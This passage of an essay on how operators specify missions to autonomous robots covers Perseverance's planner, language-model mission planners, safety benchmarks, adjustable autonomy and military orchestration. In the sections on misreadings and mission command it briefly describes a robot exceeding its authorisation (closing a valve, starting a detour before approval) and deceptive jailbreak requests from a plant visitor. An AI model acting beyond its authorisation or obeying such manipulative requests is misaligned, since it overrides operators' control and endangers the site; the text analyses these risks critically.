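paths, each reaching about six metres ahead. ENav scores every one by adding up the time it takes to drive, the cost of the ground beneath it, and an estimate of the cheapest way from its far end to the goal. For the estimate it uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the cheapest route through a network. Then it sorts the list with the cheapest path first.

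The wheel-clearance check, called Approximate Clearance Evaluation or ACE, is stricter than ENav's earlier, rough assessment of the ground. Starting with the path ENav ranked best, it places an imaginary rover at intervals along it. At each position it finds the lowest and highest ground that each wheel might touch, then works out the most the body could tilt, the most the suspension could bend and the closest the belly could come to the ground. If any result falls outside the limits the engineers set, ENav discards the path.

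The check lets the rover use gaps that earlier rovers had to avoid. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018) explains that the earlier software represented the rover as a point and enlarged each obstacle to compensate. This kept the rovers safe, but they could never straddle a rock, even one low enough to pass well beneath the belly. In Jezero Crater, where rocks cover as much as 15 to 20 percent of the ground, the old method would have left few ways through. Perseverance later crossed a boulder field half a kilometre wide in about a third of the time that earlier rovers would have needed, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*.

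After ENav finds one safe path, it keeps checking others until it reaches a set limit, then picks the one it ranks best among those that passed. The rover carries out only the first metre of an arc or the first 30 degrees of a turn, then takes new pictures and repeats the process. If ENav can't find a safe way to the goal, the rover stops and reports that it has no path. Verma and colleagues count most of these stops as normal operation, because the rover has avoided an obstacle that nobody knew about.

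### What the rover gives up when it has no time

ENav doesn't solve the planning problem exactly, because the rover's computer is too slow. One clearance check takes 10 to 20 milliseconds, and ENav would make one every 25 centimetres, or 12 for each three-metre arc. The candidates share 154 first arcs and have 1,694 second arcs, so checking them all would take 22,176 checks and more than three minutes to decide on one metre of driving.

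The rover moves slowly enough that its planner has a few seconds to compute before the current manoeuvre ends. Abcouwer and colleagues put the limit at 275 checks, a little over 1 percent of the total. If the planner needs more, the rover has to stop and wait, which also adds wear to its brakes. In simulations of difficult ground, this happened in about a fifth of the cycles.

*MLNav* (2022) explains that ENav may stop checking its list before it reaches the best path, in which case the rover takes a worse one, and that if the only safe path is at the very bottom, ENav has to work through all the others first. An operator who asks for the best safe path therefore gets a safe path that is probably fairly good. It is right to compromise on the quality of the path rather than its safety, because a longer drive takes extra minutes while a trapped wheel could end the mission.

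Abcouwer and colleagues also tried to shorten the search by training a neural network to predict where the clearance check would fail. It was right 95.3 percent of the time on height maps not used in training. The network only reorders the list, and every path still has to pass the original check, so a wrong prediction wastes computing time or leads to a longer path. The same error rate would be alarming if the network made the final decision on safety. The method considerably reduced the number of checks, but they tested it only in simulation.

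### Five kilometres in 31 days

The strongest evidence for this view comes from spring 2022, when Perseverance's scientists wanted to reach an ancient river delta. The delta was 2.4 kilometres away in a straight line across Séítah, a region of sand ripples and rocky outcrops. Rankin and colleagues report that the planners expected many days there with less than 50 metres of progress. At 50 metres a day, the crossing would have taken 48 days of driving. The planners instead took a 4.8-kilometre route round the edge, which suited ENav. They expected ENav to cover 200 to 250 metres a day on that route, which would take about 19 to 24 days.

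The campaign, known as the Rapid Traverse, lasted 31 Martian days. Perseverance covered 5,063 metres in 24 drives, a greater distance than in the previous 13 months, and its own software planned 94.8 percent of it. The previous NASA rover record for 31 Martian days was Opportunity's 1,906 metres.

Letting the rover choose its path accounts for only part of this. The mission also cut back its science to leave more hours for driving, and Perseverance has a second computer for processing images, so it can usually plan while it moves. Its predecessors stopped for about two minutes at each step. This made autonomous driving as much as ten times slower, and their operators used it for less than 7 percent of the distance. Maimone told IFLScience for *Perseverance Just Completed a Marathon on Mars* that a rover has only recently been able to drive itself at nearly its full mechanical speed.

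People still specified a good deal. They chose the route round Séítah weeks in advance and set waypoints along it, usually about 120 metres apart. When they had fresh pictures of the rover's surroundings, they typically planned as much as the first 30 metres of the day's drive themselves.

In the last three days of the campaign, the working day on Earth and the Martian day lined up so that each drive's results arrived too late for the next planning shift. The planners didn't know whether the rover had reached the end of the previous day's route, stopped halfway, or gone far off to one side to avoid rocks. They sent the old list of waypoints again with new ones added at the end, and the rover used a stored number to tell which stretch it had reached. It covered nearly 700 metres in the three days. A team drawing exact paths would have driven at most every other day, because it would have needed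 to know where the rover was before drawing the next path.

One of Perseverance's drives ended early because the rover had no safe path. On the third day of a weekend plan, its route led between two craters, and people had placed keep-out zones along the rims. The rover's estimate of its position gets worse as it drives, so it enlarges every keep-out zone by the possible error. NASA's *First Multiple-Sol Drive* reports that this can narrow a corridor by tens of metres. By the time the rover had driven 470 metres that weekend, the two enlarged zones had closed the gap, and it stopped, as the team had predicted it might. The next day, people used new pictures to determine its position, and it drove between the craters.

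This behaviour is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on stated limits, since the software kept the rover further away when it was uncertain. Perseverance lost most of a day's driving as a result, but this may happen less often now. Maimone and colleagues report that on 2 February 2026, after driving itself 159 metres, the rover worked out its position by matching its pictures against an onboard orbital map, with no help from Earth.

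### 75 percent or 90 percent

Figures for how much of its path Perseverance chooses depend on what people count. Maimone and colleagues list the distance the rover had driven in each mode up to 11 December 2025.

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVOID_ALL | Maps the ground and steers round hazards and keep-out zones | 31,857 m | 75.28% |
| GUARDED | Follows the path from Earth, but stops if its map shows an obstacle | 257 m | 0.61% |
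| UNGUARDED | Follows the path from Earth, whatever its map shows | 9,911 m | 23.42% |
| AVOID_KOZ | Steers round keep-out zones only | 0 m | 0% |

The text of the same paper puts autonomous driving at over 90 percent, and JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) repeats that figure. Verma and colleagues' definition of autonomous driving explains the gap. It covers full avoidance mode (75.08 percent of the distance driven up to September 2024), guarded mode (0.61 percent), and unguarded mode when the rover maps the ground while following a path from Earth (15.31 percent), which add up to 91 percent. Maimone and colleagues don't define the term, but the two papers share most of their authors, so they very probably use the same definition.

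In that extra 15 percent, the rover ran its mapping software but did not use the results. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, an earlier abstract by Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023), is worded more carefully and states that the navigation system evaluated 88 percent of the distance. The better figure for who chose the path is 75 percent, though even that leaves out the people who set the waypoints.

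That is still a large share. On 19 June 2025, its longest day of driving, Perseverance covered 411.7 metres on good ground and steered itself for 403 of them. The most it drove unguarded in a single day, according to the table, is 93 metres. Full avoidance was also slightly faster on average than unguarded driving, at 93 metres an hour against 82, though people tend to take over on the hardest ground.

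### What the planner cannot see

ENav uses only the shape of the ground, so before the drive people draw keep-out zones around things it should avoid but can't identify by shape. Rankin and colleagues give sand traps, rocks the scientists want to study, sample tubes and helicopters as examples.

Sand is the most obvious gap, because a program that measures tilt and roughness would rate a smooth slope of loose sand as ideal. The rover handled some small ripples near the route of the Rapid Traverse well, but partly by luck. It steered round some because their crests hid the ground behind them and left holes in its map. It drove over others, which happened to be firm enough that its wheels hardly slipped.

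Better software could close part of this gap. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) argues that wheel slip and soft soil can make a crossing difficult even where the geometry allows it, and proposes supplementing the geometric planner with a learned estimate of how easily a rover can cross the ground. A rover can learn about sand this way because it can measure sand's physical effects, such as wheels turning further than the rover moves.

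By early 2023 Perseverance had left ten sample tubes on the surface for a later mission to collect. The clearance check would not protect them, because a tube is only a few centimetres high and a wheel can roll over it without risk to the rover. Engineers could train a camera program to recognise tubes, but someone would first have to decide that tubes matter and tell them. The same is true of a rock that a geologist noticed in yesterday's pictures, or the school crossing that the delivery robot's operator forgot to mention. An operator who specifies a goal doesn't have to draw the route, but she does have to think of everything along the way that needs protecting and that the robot would not avoid on its own.

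## The case for stating intent in ordinary language

People who want operators to use ordinary language start from the same problem, which is that nobody thinks to list everything that matters. A manager who sends a new colleague to a school with a parcel doesn't tell him to let children cross first or to keep the parcel out of the rain. Most of what people want from a helper goes unsaid, and anyone who tried to write it all down as keep-out zones and penalties would never finish.

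A large language model, a program trained on a large amount of human writing to continue text, may be able to fill the gap, because people have written about parcels, rain and school crossings. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, tests whether such models know, for example, that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand a child hot coffee.

Suppose painters are working on a tank at the chemical plant, and the operator tells the pump robot, "See if the cooling-water pump is leaking, and don't get in the painters' way." To specify this formally, she would have to find out where the painters are, draw a zone around them and redraw it whenever they moved. She might well forget to account for the wet paint. A model that has learned from text about painters could keep the robot away from their ladders and the fresh paint without further instructions.

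Ordinary language also lets people who can't program use robots. A maintenance technician knows far more about pumps than the software engineer, but he may not know what penalty to put on gravel. If he can talk to the robot, he can also change his mind halfway through a task and send it to look at a valve, even if nobody designed a button for that.

This view is compatible with the planners described earlier. In most designs the language model takes over the mission planner's work, and ordinary software still finds the path and turns the wheels.

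### From a sentence to a movement

In *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) describe a drone and a small wheeled robot that carry out missions together. The robots' language planner, SPINE, sends queries by radio to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

The software writes out a map as text so that the model can read it. The map is made up of labelled points and links. Some points are places where the robot can stand, and a link between two of them means the way is clear. Other points are objects, and a link from an object to a place means the robot can see the object from there.

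In one mission, the operator had heard that a bridge was blocked and asked the robot to check. The model listed cars, trucks, bicycles, pedestrians, construction cones, debris and barriers as things that might block a bridge, and the robot's object detector then looked for them. With a formal goal, the operator would have had to write the list herself.

Next the model chose from a fixed set of skills, including driving to a point, mapping an area, asking the user for clarification and giving a final answer. Its plan for the bridge was to go to the point road_5 and then map bridge_1. The model has to give a reason for each plan, which the researchers expect to reduce invented details. A separate program, the validator, checks that every step uses a real skill correctly and that the map allows it. If a step fails, the validator returns the reason to the model, which tries again.

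The robot then drove to the bridge and added a cone, two people and a car to the map. The model, which revises its plan after every step, received these changes and answered that the bridge was probably blocked. If the map wrongly shows a route as clear and the robot can't get through, the robot gives up after a set time, and the software deletes that link so the model can choose another way.

The model therefore never steers the robot. It can send the robot to the wrong bridge, but it can't create a new way of controlling the wheels.

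Some systems work without a menu of skills. *Grounded Vision-Language Navigation for UAVs with Open-Vocabulary Goal Understanding* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model rewrites the instruction, a second model matches it to a picture of the goal, and a planner produces waypoints for a drone to fly there. The researchers flew the drone indoors and outdoors, with both direct and indirect instructions.

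### Missions on the ground

Cladera and colleagues tested seven conversational instructions. The ground robot attempted the first five without the drone, using maps the researchers had made from satellite pictures.

| Instruction, in short | What made it difficult | Successes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check reported activity near the red houses | Long drive; nobody had marked any people on the map | 1 of 3 | 1,200 m |
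| Inspect the black vehicle at the end of the driveway | The vehicle was at the beginning of the driveway | 2 of 2 | 231 m |
| Check whether the bridge is blocked | The map showed a bridge but no blockage | 4 of 4 | 265 m |
| See if there is activity near the gate | The robot had to find and report a person | 1 of 1 | 132 m |
| Identify the parking lot 30 metres east of the bridge | The parking lot was not on the map | 1 of 1 | 450 m |

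The robot succeeded in nine of eleven attempts, and neither failure came from misunderstanding the instruction. In one, a gust of leaves disrupted the laser scanner and the robot lost track of its position. In the other, it lost its radio link and could no longer reach the language model. The second failure shows a drawback of relying on a distant model, whereas Perseverance's planner keeps working when Earth is out of reach. A model small enough to run on the robot would avoid this problem, and the researchers want to move toward this.

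The black vehicle example best supports stating intent in ordinary language. The operator's instruction was wrong, and a robot given the coordinates of the far end of the driveway would have driven there and inspected nothing. The language planner detected the mismatch with the description and found the right vehicle.

A further experiment compared three ways of preparing the ground robot. The robot was told to triage a chemical spill about 100 metres away in a given direction, and the model had to work out that it should look for barrels and people. With a full map from satellite pictures, the robot succeeded in all three attempts. Without a map it failed in all three, because the model was poor at exploring unknown ground. When the drone flew ahead and sent it a map, it succeeded in five of six. With so few attempts, the true success rate in that last condition could, by a standard calculation,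 be anywhere from about 36 percent to over 99 percent. The comparison still shows fairly clearly that the model needed a good map as well as a clear instruction.

The operator gave the last two of the seven instructions in demonstrations with the drone in an office park, asking the robot first to check reports of construction and then to search for people. The robot drove itself 90 percent of the time in the first demonstration and 93 percent in the second. A safety driver took over for buses, puddles, potholes and kerbs. In the search, the system found five people, made one false detection and missed someone in full view of the camera.

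The operator was also busy, even though her instructions were short. She sent 21 messages in 35 minutes during the first demonstration and 19 in 40 minutes during the second, or about one every two minutes. The researchers did this deliberately to show that a person could redirect the robots, but it is closer to a conversation than to handing over a mission. They also relied on more than language. The drone followed waypoints that people had set beforehand to keep it away from unsafe areas, and the satellite maps helped keep the ground robot out of ditches it couldn't detect.

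### Short instructions for simulated drones

People tend to give shorter instructions than the ones engineers use to train robots. In *Speaking the Navigator's Language*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They tested a program that flies a simulated drone according to written instructions, using 203 flights. The original instructions were detailed. For example, one was to turn right and go straight for 30 metres to a grey rectangular building with a flat roof. The researchers then asked 16 people to describe the same flights in their own words, and got instructions like "Fly toward the building ahead."

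The drone succeeded on 31.03 percent of flights with the detailed instructions and 11.33 percent with the human ones. Since the routes, starting points and flying software were the same, the difference came from the wording. This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people can simply talk to robots.

The researchers' remedy, called TGIT, is a second model that uses the drone's camera picture to rewrite a short instruction as a detailed one. To get enough training examples, they had a language model shorten the original instructions in the style of the human ones. They picked flights on which the drone succeeded with the detailed version but failed with the short one, because the wording was probably at fault. For each flight, TGIT wrote three new versions of the instruction, and the researchers tested them all in the simulator. Half of a version's score depended on whether the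 flight succeeded, and the rest on how direct the path was and how close the drone ended to its target. The researchers then trained TGIT to prefer the higher-scoring versions.

| Instructions | Without TGIT | With TGIT |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed originals | 31.03% | not tested |
| Shortened by a language model | 15.27% | 37.93% |
| Written by people | 11.33% | 32.51% |

With TGIT, the drone did better on vague instructions than it had on detailed ones. The 37.93 percent figure is for machine-shortened instructions, in a simulated scene that also supplied TGIT's training flights. The figure for human instructions is more relevant to real users, but the paper reports it in the results and then says in the discussion that TGIT's performance on human instructions was not measured.

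Even at a success rate of 37.93 percent, the drone failed on 126 of 203 flights, although it only had to finish within 20 metres of the target. Much of this failure comes from the flying software. In scenes that were new to the software, TGIT raised success on shortened instructions from 4.95 to 20.79 percent. With another navigation program, AirVLN, the drone never succeeded in new scenes, whatever the instructions. Chen and colleagues conclude that better wording can help a drone use the skills it already has but can't give it new ones.

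The training method also depends on the fact that these programs can send the drone to different places when given two instructions with nearly the same meaning. The operator cannot know which phrasing works. TGIT learns this by trial and error in a simulator, but it rewrites the instruction only once, before take-off, and cannot correct it when the drone sees something unexpected.

### Factory robots and drone swarms

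Newer systems also use learned models for the movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's models for controlling humanoid robots. One of them, described in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), interprets video, calls software tools and coordinates several robots. Another, a vision-language-action model, converts pictures and words directly into motor commands. In an example from *Gemini Robotics 2* (ETV Bharat, 2026), someone asks a humanoid to "put the watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf", and it picks up the can, walks to the shelves and puts the can in the bin.

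The demonstration is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*, Google had trained the model specifically on every task in its launch video. The instruction also leaves little for the robot to infer, since it names the object, the bin and the shelf.

In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced an improved model in November. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a humanoid using it sorted metal brackets onto trays in the order each car needed, in two working Mercedes-Benz factories, and succeeded 96 percent of the time. The figure comes from Google, and nobody outside the company has verified it. Even if it is accurate, the pilot mainly tests dexterity, because sorting brackets is a repetitive job that an engineer could specify with a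 formal goal.

Parada herself describes a trade-off between the highest accuracy on particular jobs and the ability to do many different ones, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. The main attraction of ordinary language is that people can ask for jobs nobody planned for, and a robot's high score on one rehearsed job is a poor guide to how it would handle them.

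The US military wants plain language for a different reason. It has more and more uncrewed vehicles, and a commander can't steer each one. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest with up to 100 million dollars in awards for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for a whole fleet. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan says people should be able to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" as they already do when they command, without menus or programming. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) reports that the aim is for any member of the armed forces to be able to do this.

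DroneDJ (2026) lists five phases in the contest, from software alone to live demonstrations, and companies must complete each phase to enter the next. The contest is good evidence that the military wants such a system, but an announcement can't show that one works.

Some companies want to keep the language model's part small. *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) cites two unnamed people who said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions for the drones, and would not operate the swarm or choose targets. This limits what the model can do by itself, but it could still mistranslate an order. If an order to hold east of a river is translated as west, every drone could end up on the wrong bank even if the rest of the system works perfectly.

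### When a misreading looks like a plan

The main objection to ordinary language is that the operator may not find out when the model has misunderstood her. If she mistypes a waypoint, the autopilot may reject the mission because the point is too far away. If she gives a goal the robot can't reach, the planner reports that there is no path. But when the model misreads a sentence, it often produces a reasonable plan for a different job.

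Suppose the operator asks the robot to check "the pump by the tank", meaning P-21. The robot goes to P-12, which is beside another tank. It photographs a dry shaft seal and reports no leak. The software hasn't failed, so there is no error message. The operator closes the job, although P-21 is still leaking.

This makes the example of the black vehicle on the driveway seem less reassuring. The model was right to ignore part of the instruction, because the operator had made a mistake. But if she had been right and her map had been out of date, the same behaviour would have sent the robot to the wrong car.

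*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used simulated household robots to measure how often models go wrong at three levels: the meaning of a safety rule, the plan, and the robot's movements, or trajectory.

For the first level, the researchers gave each model safety rules in English and asked it to rewrite them in temporal logic, a notation for rules about time and order. One such rule is that if the stove is on, the robot must eventually turn it off. A program then checked whether the model's version was logically equivalent to the correct one. For the second level, the models wrote plans for 91 long household tasks, and the program checked these against the rules. For the third level, the models controlled a robot in a different simulator, which represents distances and physical contact in more detail.

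| Model | Rules with invalid syntax | Rules with the correct meaning | Plans both safe and successful | Trajectories both safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 71.4% | 86.9% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 76.4% | 87.7% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 84.6% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.0% | 84.5% | 88.8% | 15.0% |

The first two columns of figures support the objection. GPT-5.5 made no syntax errors, but more than a quarter of its rules had the wrong meaning, and a program that checked only whether rules were well formed would have accepted them all. The chance of an error also grows with the number of rules in a mission. If a model gets each rule right 76 percent of the time and the operator states three, it gets all three right only about 44 percent of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Not all of these errors are dangerous. A rule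 that is stricter than the operator intended counts as wrong in this test, but it may only waste time.

Safety drops sharply from the plan to the trajectory. A plan to put down a phone can be safe, but the robot may still leave the phone where it gets wet. The two levels used different simulators and partly different tasks, so the drop does not reflect execution errors alone. Still, a model can evidently understand a rule and fail to follow it. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest for meaning among these four models, but only 15 percent of its trajectories were both safe and successful.

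A model might also do more than the operator authorised. Suppose she asks the robot only to check P-21, and it finds a leak and closes a valve to stop it. That could cut off cooling water that another part of the plant needs.

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language may also take them from the wrong person. A visitor to the plant might tell the pump robot that the operator wants a drain valve open. Google has published a set of such deceptive requests, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, to test whether people can trick a robot into doing something dangerous. Infobae reports that Google's newest supervising model resisted 99.5 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for an earlier one. UA.News gives 98.8 and 73.5 percent. Both sets of figures come from Google, and neither report explains why they differ. Both show a large improvement, but a model that resisted 98.8 percent of 1,500 requests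 would still accept 18.

### Checking the plan before the robot moves

Supporters reply that a person or a program can check the model's plan before anything moves, so nobody has to trust the model. A language model's plan is often short enough to read at a glance. If the robot displays "go to P-12, photograph the shaft seal, return", the operator can see at once that the robot has the wrong pump. The display has to use the pump's number, because repeating her phrase, "the pump by the tank", would hide the mistake.

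If each plan takes ten seconds to read, the operator with thirty robots can read a shift's 120 plans in 20 minutes, while drawing the routes would take her ten hours.

Programs can check plans too, and Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that the type of program matters a great deal. They let Claude Opus 4.7 revise its work up to three times, with feedback from either another copy of the model acting as a judge or SENTINEL's logic checker, which shows exactly where a rule was broken. Both checkers increased task completion by similar amounts, but the logic checker increased the share of trajectories that were both safe and successful by 14.6 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for the judge. The judge missed the hazard in nearly 83 percent of unsafe trajectories.

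In one case, the task was to heat food in a microwave that already had a metal object inside. The model never dealt with the metal in three rounds with the judge's feedback, but with the logic checker's feedback it added a step in the second round to take the metal out first.

The logic checker could catch this only because someone had written a rule against running a microwave with metal inside. This seriously limits the reply, because the case for ordinary language rests on the many things the operator never thinks to mention, and a formal checker has no rules for those unless an engineer thought of them first. Asking a language model to write the missing rules would help, but the same misunderstanding could then affect both the plan and the check. SENTINEL also examines only a sample of possible runs, so it can find violations but can't prove there are none.

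The validator in Cladera and colleagues' system has similar limits. It can reject a route that the map shows as blocked, but it relies on the robot's own perception, and in the second demonstration the robot tried to drive over a kerb it hadn't detected. A check before the start therefore can't replace monitoring the robot while it moves. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its own safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, which together stop most accidents. This works only if the safeguards have different weaknesses, and two language models trained on much the same text may well share some.

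The robot can also ask when an instruction is unclear, as SPINE can with its clarification skill. This works if the model detects that the instruction has two possible meanings. If P-21 is missing from the robot's map, "the pump by the tank" matches only one pump, so the robot has no reason to ask.

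## The case for adjusting how much is specified

An operator can add to the specification during a mission by answering the robot's questions. The fourth group, which builds on that possibility, thinks no single amount of detail suits a whole mission, so the operator should be able to specify more at some times and less at others.

On the pump robot's night round, the yard between the gate and the east block is empty, and a goal is enough to get the robot across it. Beside the painters' scaffolding, the operator would rather draw the route herself, and at a seized drain valve she wants the joystick. If she had to instruct the robot the same way all night, she would either draw routes across an empty yard or let the planner find its own way past the scaffolding. Each of the other three groups could be right about part of the night.

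### Overload and loss of awareness

An operator who draws every route for thirty robots runs out of time, but one who specifies very little may be unable to help when a robot gets stuck. Suppose a robot planning its own tour stops between two tanks because it can't find a path. If the operator had drawn the route, she would know where the robot was heading and why it had avoided the south gate. Because she gave it only a mission, she must first work out what it was trying to do and which routes it has already ruled out.

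Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014) to see how general this problem is. As machines took over more of the work, routine performance improved and people's workload tended to fall, though less clearly. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it coped worse and were less aware of what was going on. These problems were most likely to appear when the machine went from analysing information to selecting the action. For the pump robot, that is the step from software that marks blocked roads on the operator's map to software that picks the road, which falls roughly between specifying waypoints and specifying goals.

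Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it, so the finding may not hold everywhere. Experienced crews may have ways of keeping track that laboratory volunteers lack.

An older experiment bears more directly on whether to vary how much a person specifies. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people did several flight-simulator tasks while an automatic system monitored the engines. They noticed few of that system's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some of them then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes and handed the task back. Afterwards they caught significantly more failures than before, although the automation was the same. By analogy, an operator who draws one route an hour by hand might be readier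 to intervene when the robot plans the others, although monitoring engine gauges is very different from routing robots.

### Calling a play

Miller and Parasuraman (2007) worked out how operators could vary how detailed their instructions are without switching between separate systems. Their *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* borrows from team sports, in which a captain calls a rehearsed play by name and the players know their parts. The captain can also add a detail, such as which side to attack.

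For a robot, a play is a named task that the operator and the software both break down into the same tree of subtasks. "Inspect a pump" divides into getting there, choosing a viewpoint and taking readings, and each of those divides again. The operator can call the play by name and let the planner fill in the rest, or go down any branch and set the details she cares about. The table shows one play specified to four depths.

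| What the operator specifies | What the software still decides |
|---|---|
| "Inspect P-21" | Route, viewpoint, instruments, order of readings |
| The same, with the thermal camera | Route, viewpoint, order of readings |
| The same, by the north road | Exact path along the road, viewpoint, order of readings |
| The same, with six waypoints and a stopping point | How to steer between waypoints, order of readings |

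An operator can specify one branch of the mission in detail and another only loosely, for instance by fixing the whole route but letting the robot choose which readings to take. This avoids much of what the Defense Science Board disliked about levels of autonomy, since nobody has to assign a single number to the whole mission.

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) asked people to direct a team of robots in a simulated game of capture the flag against a team of the same size, using automated plays, waypoints or both. People did best when they could use both, though they reported a slightly higher workload. In a further experiment that compared eight versions of the controls, the flexible ones helped people with four robots but not those with eight, who may not have had time to choose well how much to specify.

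Someone also has to write the plays. If no play covers a pool of unknown liquid under the pump, the operator must steer by hand or describe the job from scratch.

### A commander's intent and a 5 percent limit

Armies have long delegated to people in a similar way. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose, the limits and the result wanted, and the subordinate works out how to achieve it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating military robots as subordinates of this kind. This approach would replace "meaningful human control", which the paper defines as direct oversight by a person who can intervene in what the system does. Such oversight depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, and the paper argues that it also wastes the machine's speed.

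A story about a wounded soldier illustrates the proposal. Enemy missiles prevent aircraft from reaching him, so the commander decides to send him to a field hospital by uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly hidden one under trees, and a well-hidden one that is steep and slow. For each, it estimates the travel time, the chance of detection, the energy needed and the chance of a breakdown. The commander chooses the second route and puts concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report at once if the risk of detection rises above normal limits, and must notify her with a recommendation if leaving the planned route adds more than 5 percent to the total travel time. Before it leaves, the vehicle gives a "back brief", repeating the mission, the route and the main limits so that she can catch any misunderstanding.

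The vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3 percent to the journey, so it sends a short message and carries on. Later a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle reports this and starts the detour even though the message doesn't get through. The commander's approval arrives when the vehicle is partway round.

The vehicle is fictional and nobody has tested the arrangement, but Hepworth and colleagues use the story to raise an earlier author's ratings of how well machines can follow the principles of mission command. They change "commander's intent", for example, from "yes and no" to "yes". The story isn't evidence that a real robot would choose well, because its writers decided that the detour would turn out well.

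The example is more useful as a test of how such an order should be worded. The commander required a report but never said whether the vehicle had to wait for an answer. Hepworth and colleagues treat its early start as the initiative a good subordinate would show, but a commander who expected a chance to veto would call it disobedience. She also didn't specify whether the 5 percent threshold for reporting applied to each delay or to the total. On a 40-minute trip, 5 percent is two minutes. Slowing down adds about one minute and the detour nearly three, but a vehicle that judged each delay separately could add several 4 percent delays without ever having to report. The commander also needed to decide what the vehicle should do if it couldn't reach her, as drone operators already do for a failed link. A back brief that ended "if I cannot reach you, I will take the detour" would have shown her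 that she hadn't.

### The US Navy's test of September 2026

The US Navy has started to connect human plans with aircraft that can carry them out in different ways. On 10 September 2026 it tested Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning, or CAMP, with an MQ-20 Avenger, a large uncrewed jet that stood in for future combat aircraft. According to AVweb, planners used the Navy's existing software to set each aircraft's role, timing, authorities and limitations. CAMP then translated these into a form the aircraft could use for its part of the mission. The Navy wants planners to be able to use the same plan with different aircraft without rewriting it.

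Accounts differ on how much the aircraft decided. Ceder (2026), in *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*, describes a plan that told it what to do and when, which sounds close to a timed list of commands. General Atomics, the aircraft's maker, says in a press release, *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (Seapower, 2026), that the software understood the commander's intent and used its own judgement to adapt the plan as events changed. Both accounts could be right if the plan fixed some things and left others open. But the company is selling the software, and some of the aircraft in the exercise were simulated, so its stronger claim needs independent support.

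The authorities matter most to this view because planners could widen or narrow them without rewriting the mission. In April, Naval Today's *US Navy taps GA-ASI for next-gen CAMP project* (2026) listed "AI decision thresholds" and configurable rules of engagement among the things the project would demonstrate. Such a threshold could serve the same purpose as the 5 percent limit in the story of the wounded soldier. The September flight is evidence that planners' settings can reach an aircraft in usable form, but it didn't test whether adjusting them leads to better missions.

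### Three levels of control in a quarry

*MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes an outdoor trial of adjustable control in which a team of robots prospected for minerals in a Swiss quarry on a simulated lunar mission. The operator could intervene at three levels.

At the mission level, the operator works with objectives, each of which pairs a place on a shared map with a type of job, such as exploring the spot or measuring a rock. The robots choose which objectives to take. Each robot scores the objectives by its suitability for the job, the distance and the battery the trip would use, and drops any that another robot has scored higher. At the task level, the operator directs a single robot, for instance by sending it to a position or starting a preset arm movement. At the driver level, she steers it by hand. She can move one robot down a level while the rest stay at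 the mission level.

Even at the top level, the operator influences the robots through the weights in the scores they use to rank objectives. The wheeled robot, Husky, had slipped in the mud on earlier days, so the team heavily penalized long drives. Husky then tended to choose nearby objectives.

The final test lasted 40 minutes and took place in February on wet ground with snow. The team had planned to use five robots, but water had damaged the only one that could pick out rocks by itself, so the operator added objectives by hand. Another robot, Spot, started with a software fault that kept it from choosing objectives, so the operator steered it by joystick for part of the mission. The robots completed 14 of their 17 measurement tasks.

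A team with only mission-level autonomy could not have used Spot until someone fixed it. Instead, Spot served as a moving camera and helped guide another robot to its first measurements. That is a good argument for keeping lower levels of autonomy available, though a single run with no comparison group can't show how much they added. The phrase "single operator" also needs some care, because scientists at a second workstation chose the exact points to measure.

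### How many robots one person can supervise

The usual estimate of how many robots one person can handle is called fan-out. It needs two figures. Neglect time is how long a robot can work usefully before it needs attention again, and interaction time is how long the operator takes to give it that attention. Then

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a robot works for 180 seconds on its own and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can serve six others while it works, for a total of 180 / 30 + 1 = 7 robots.

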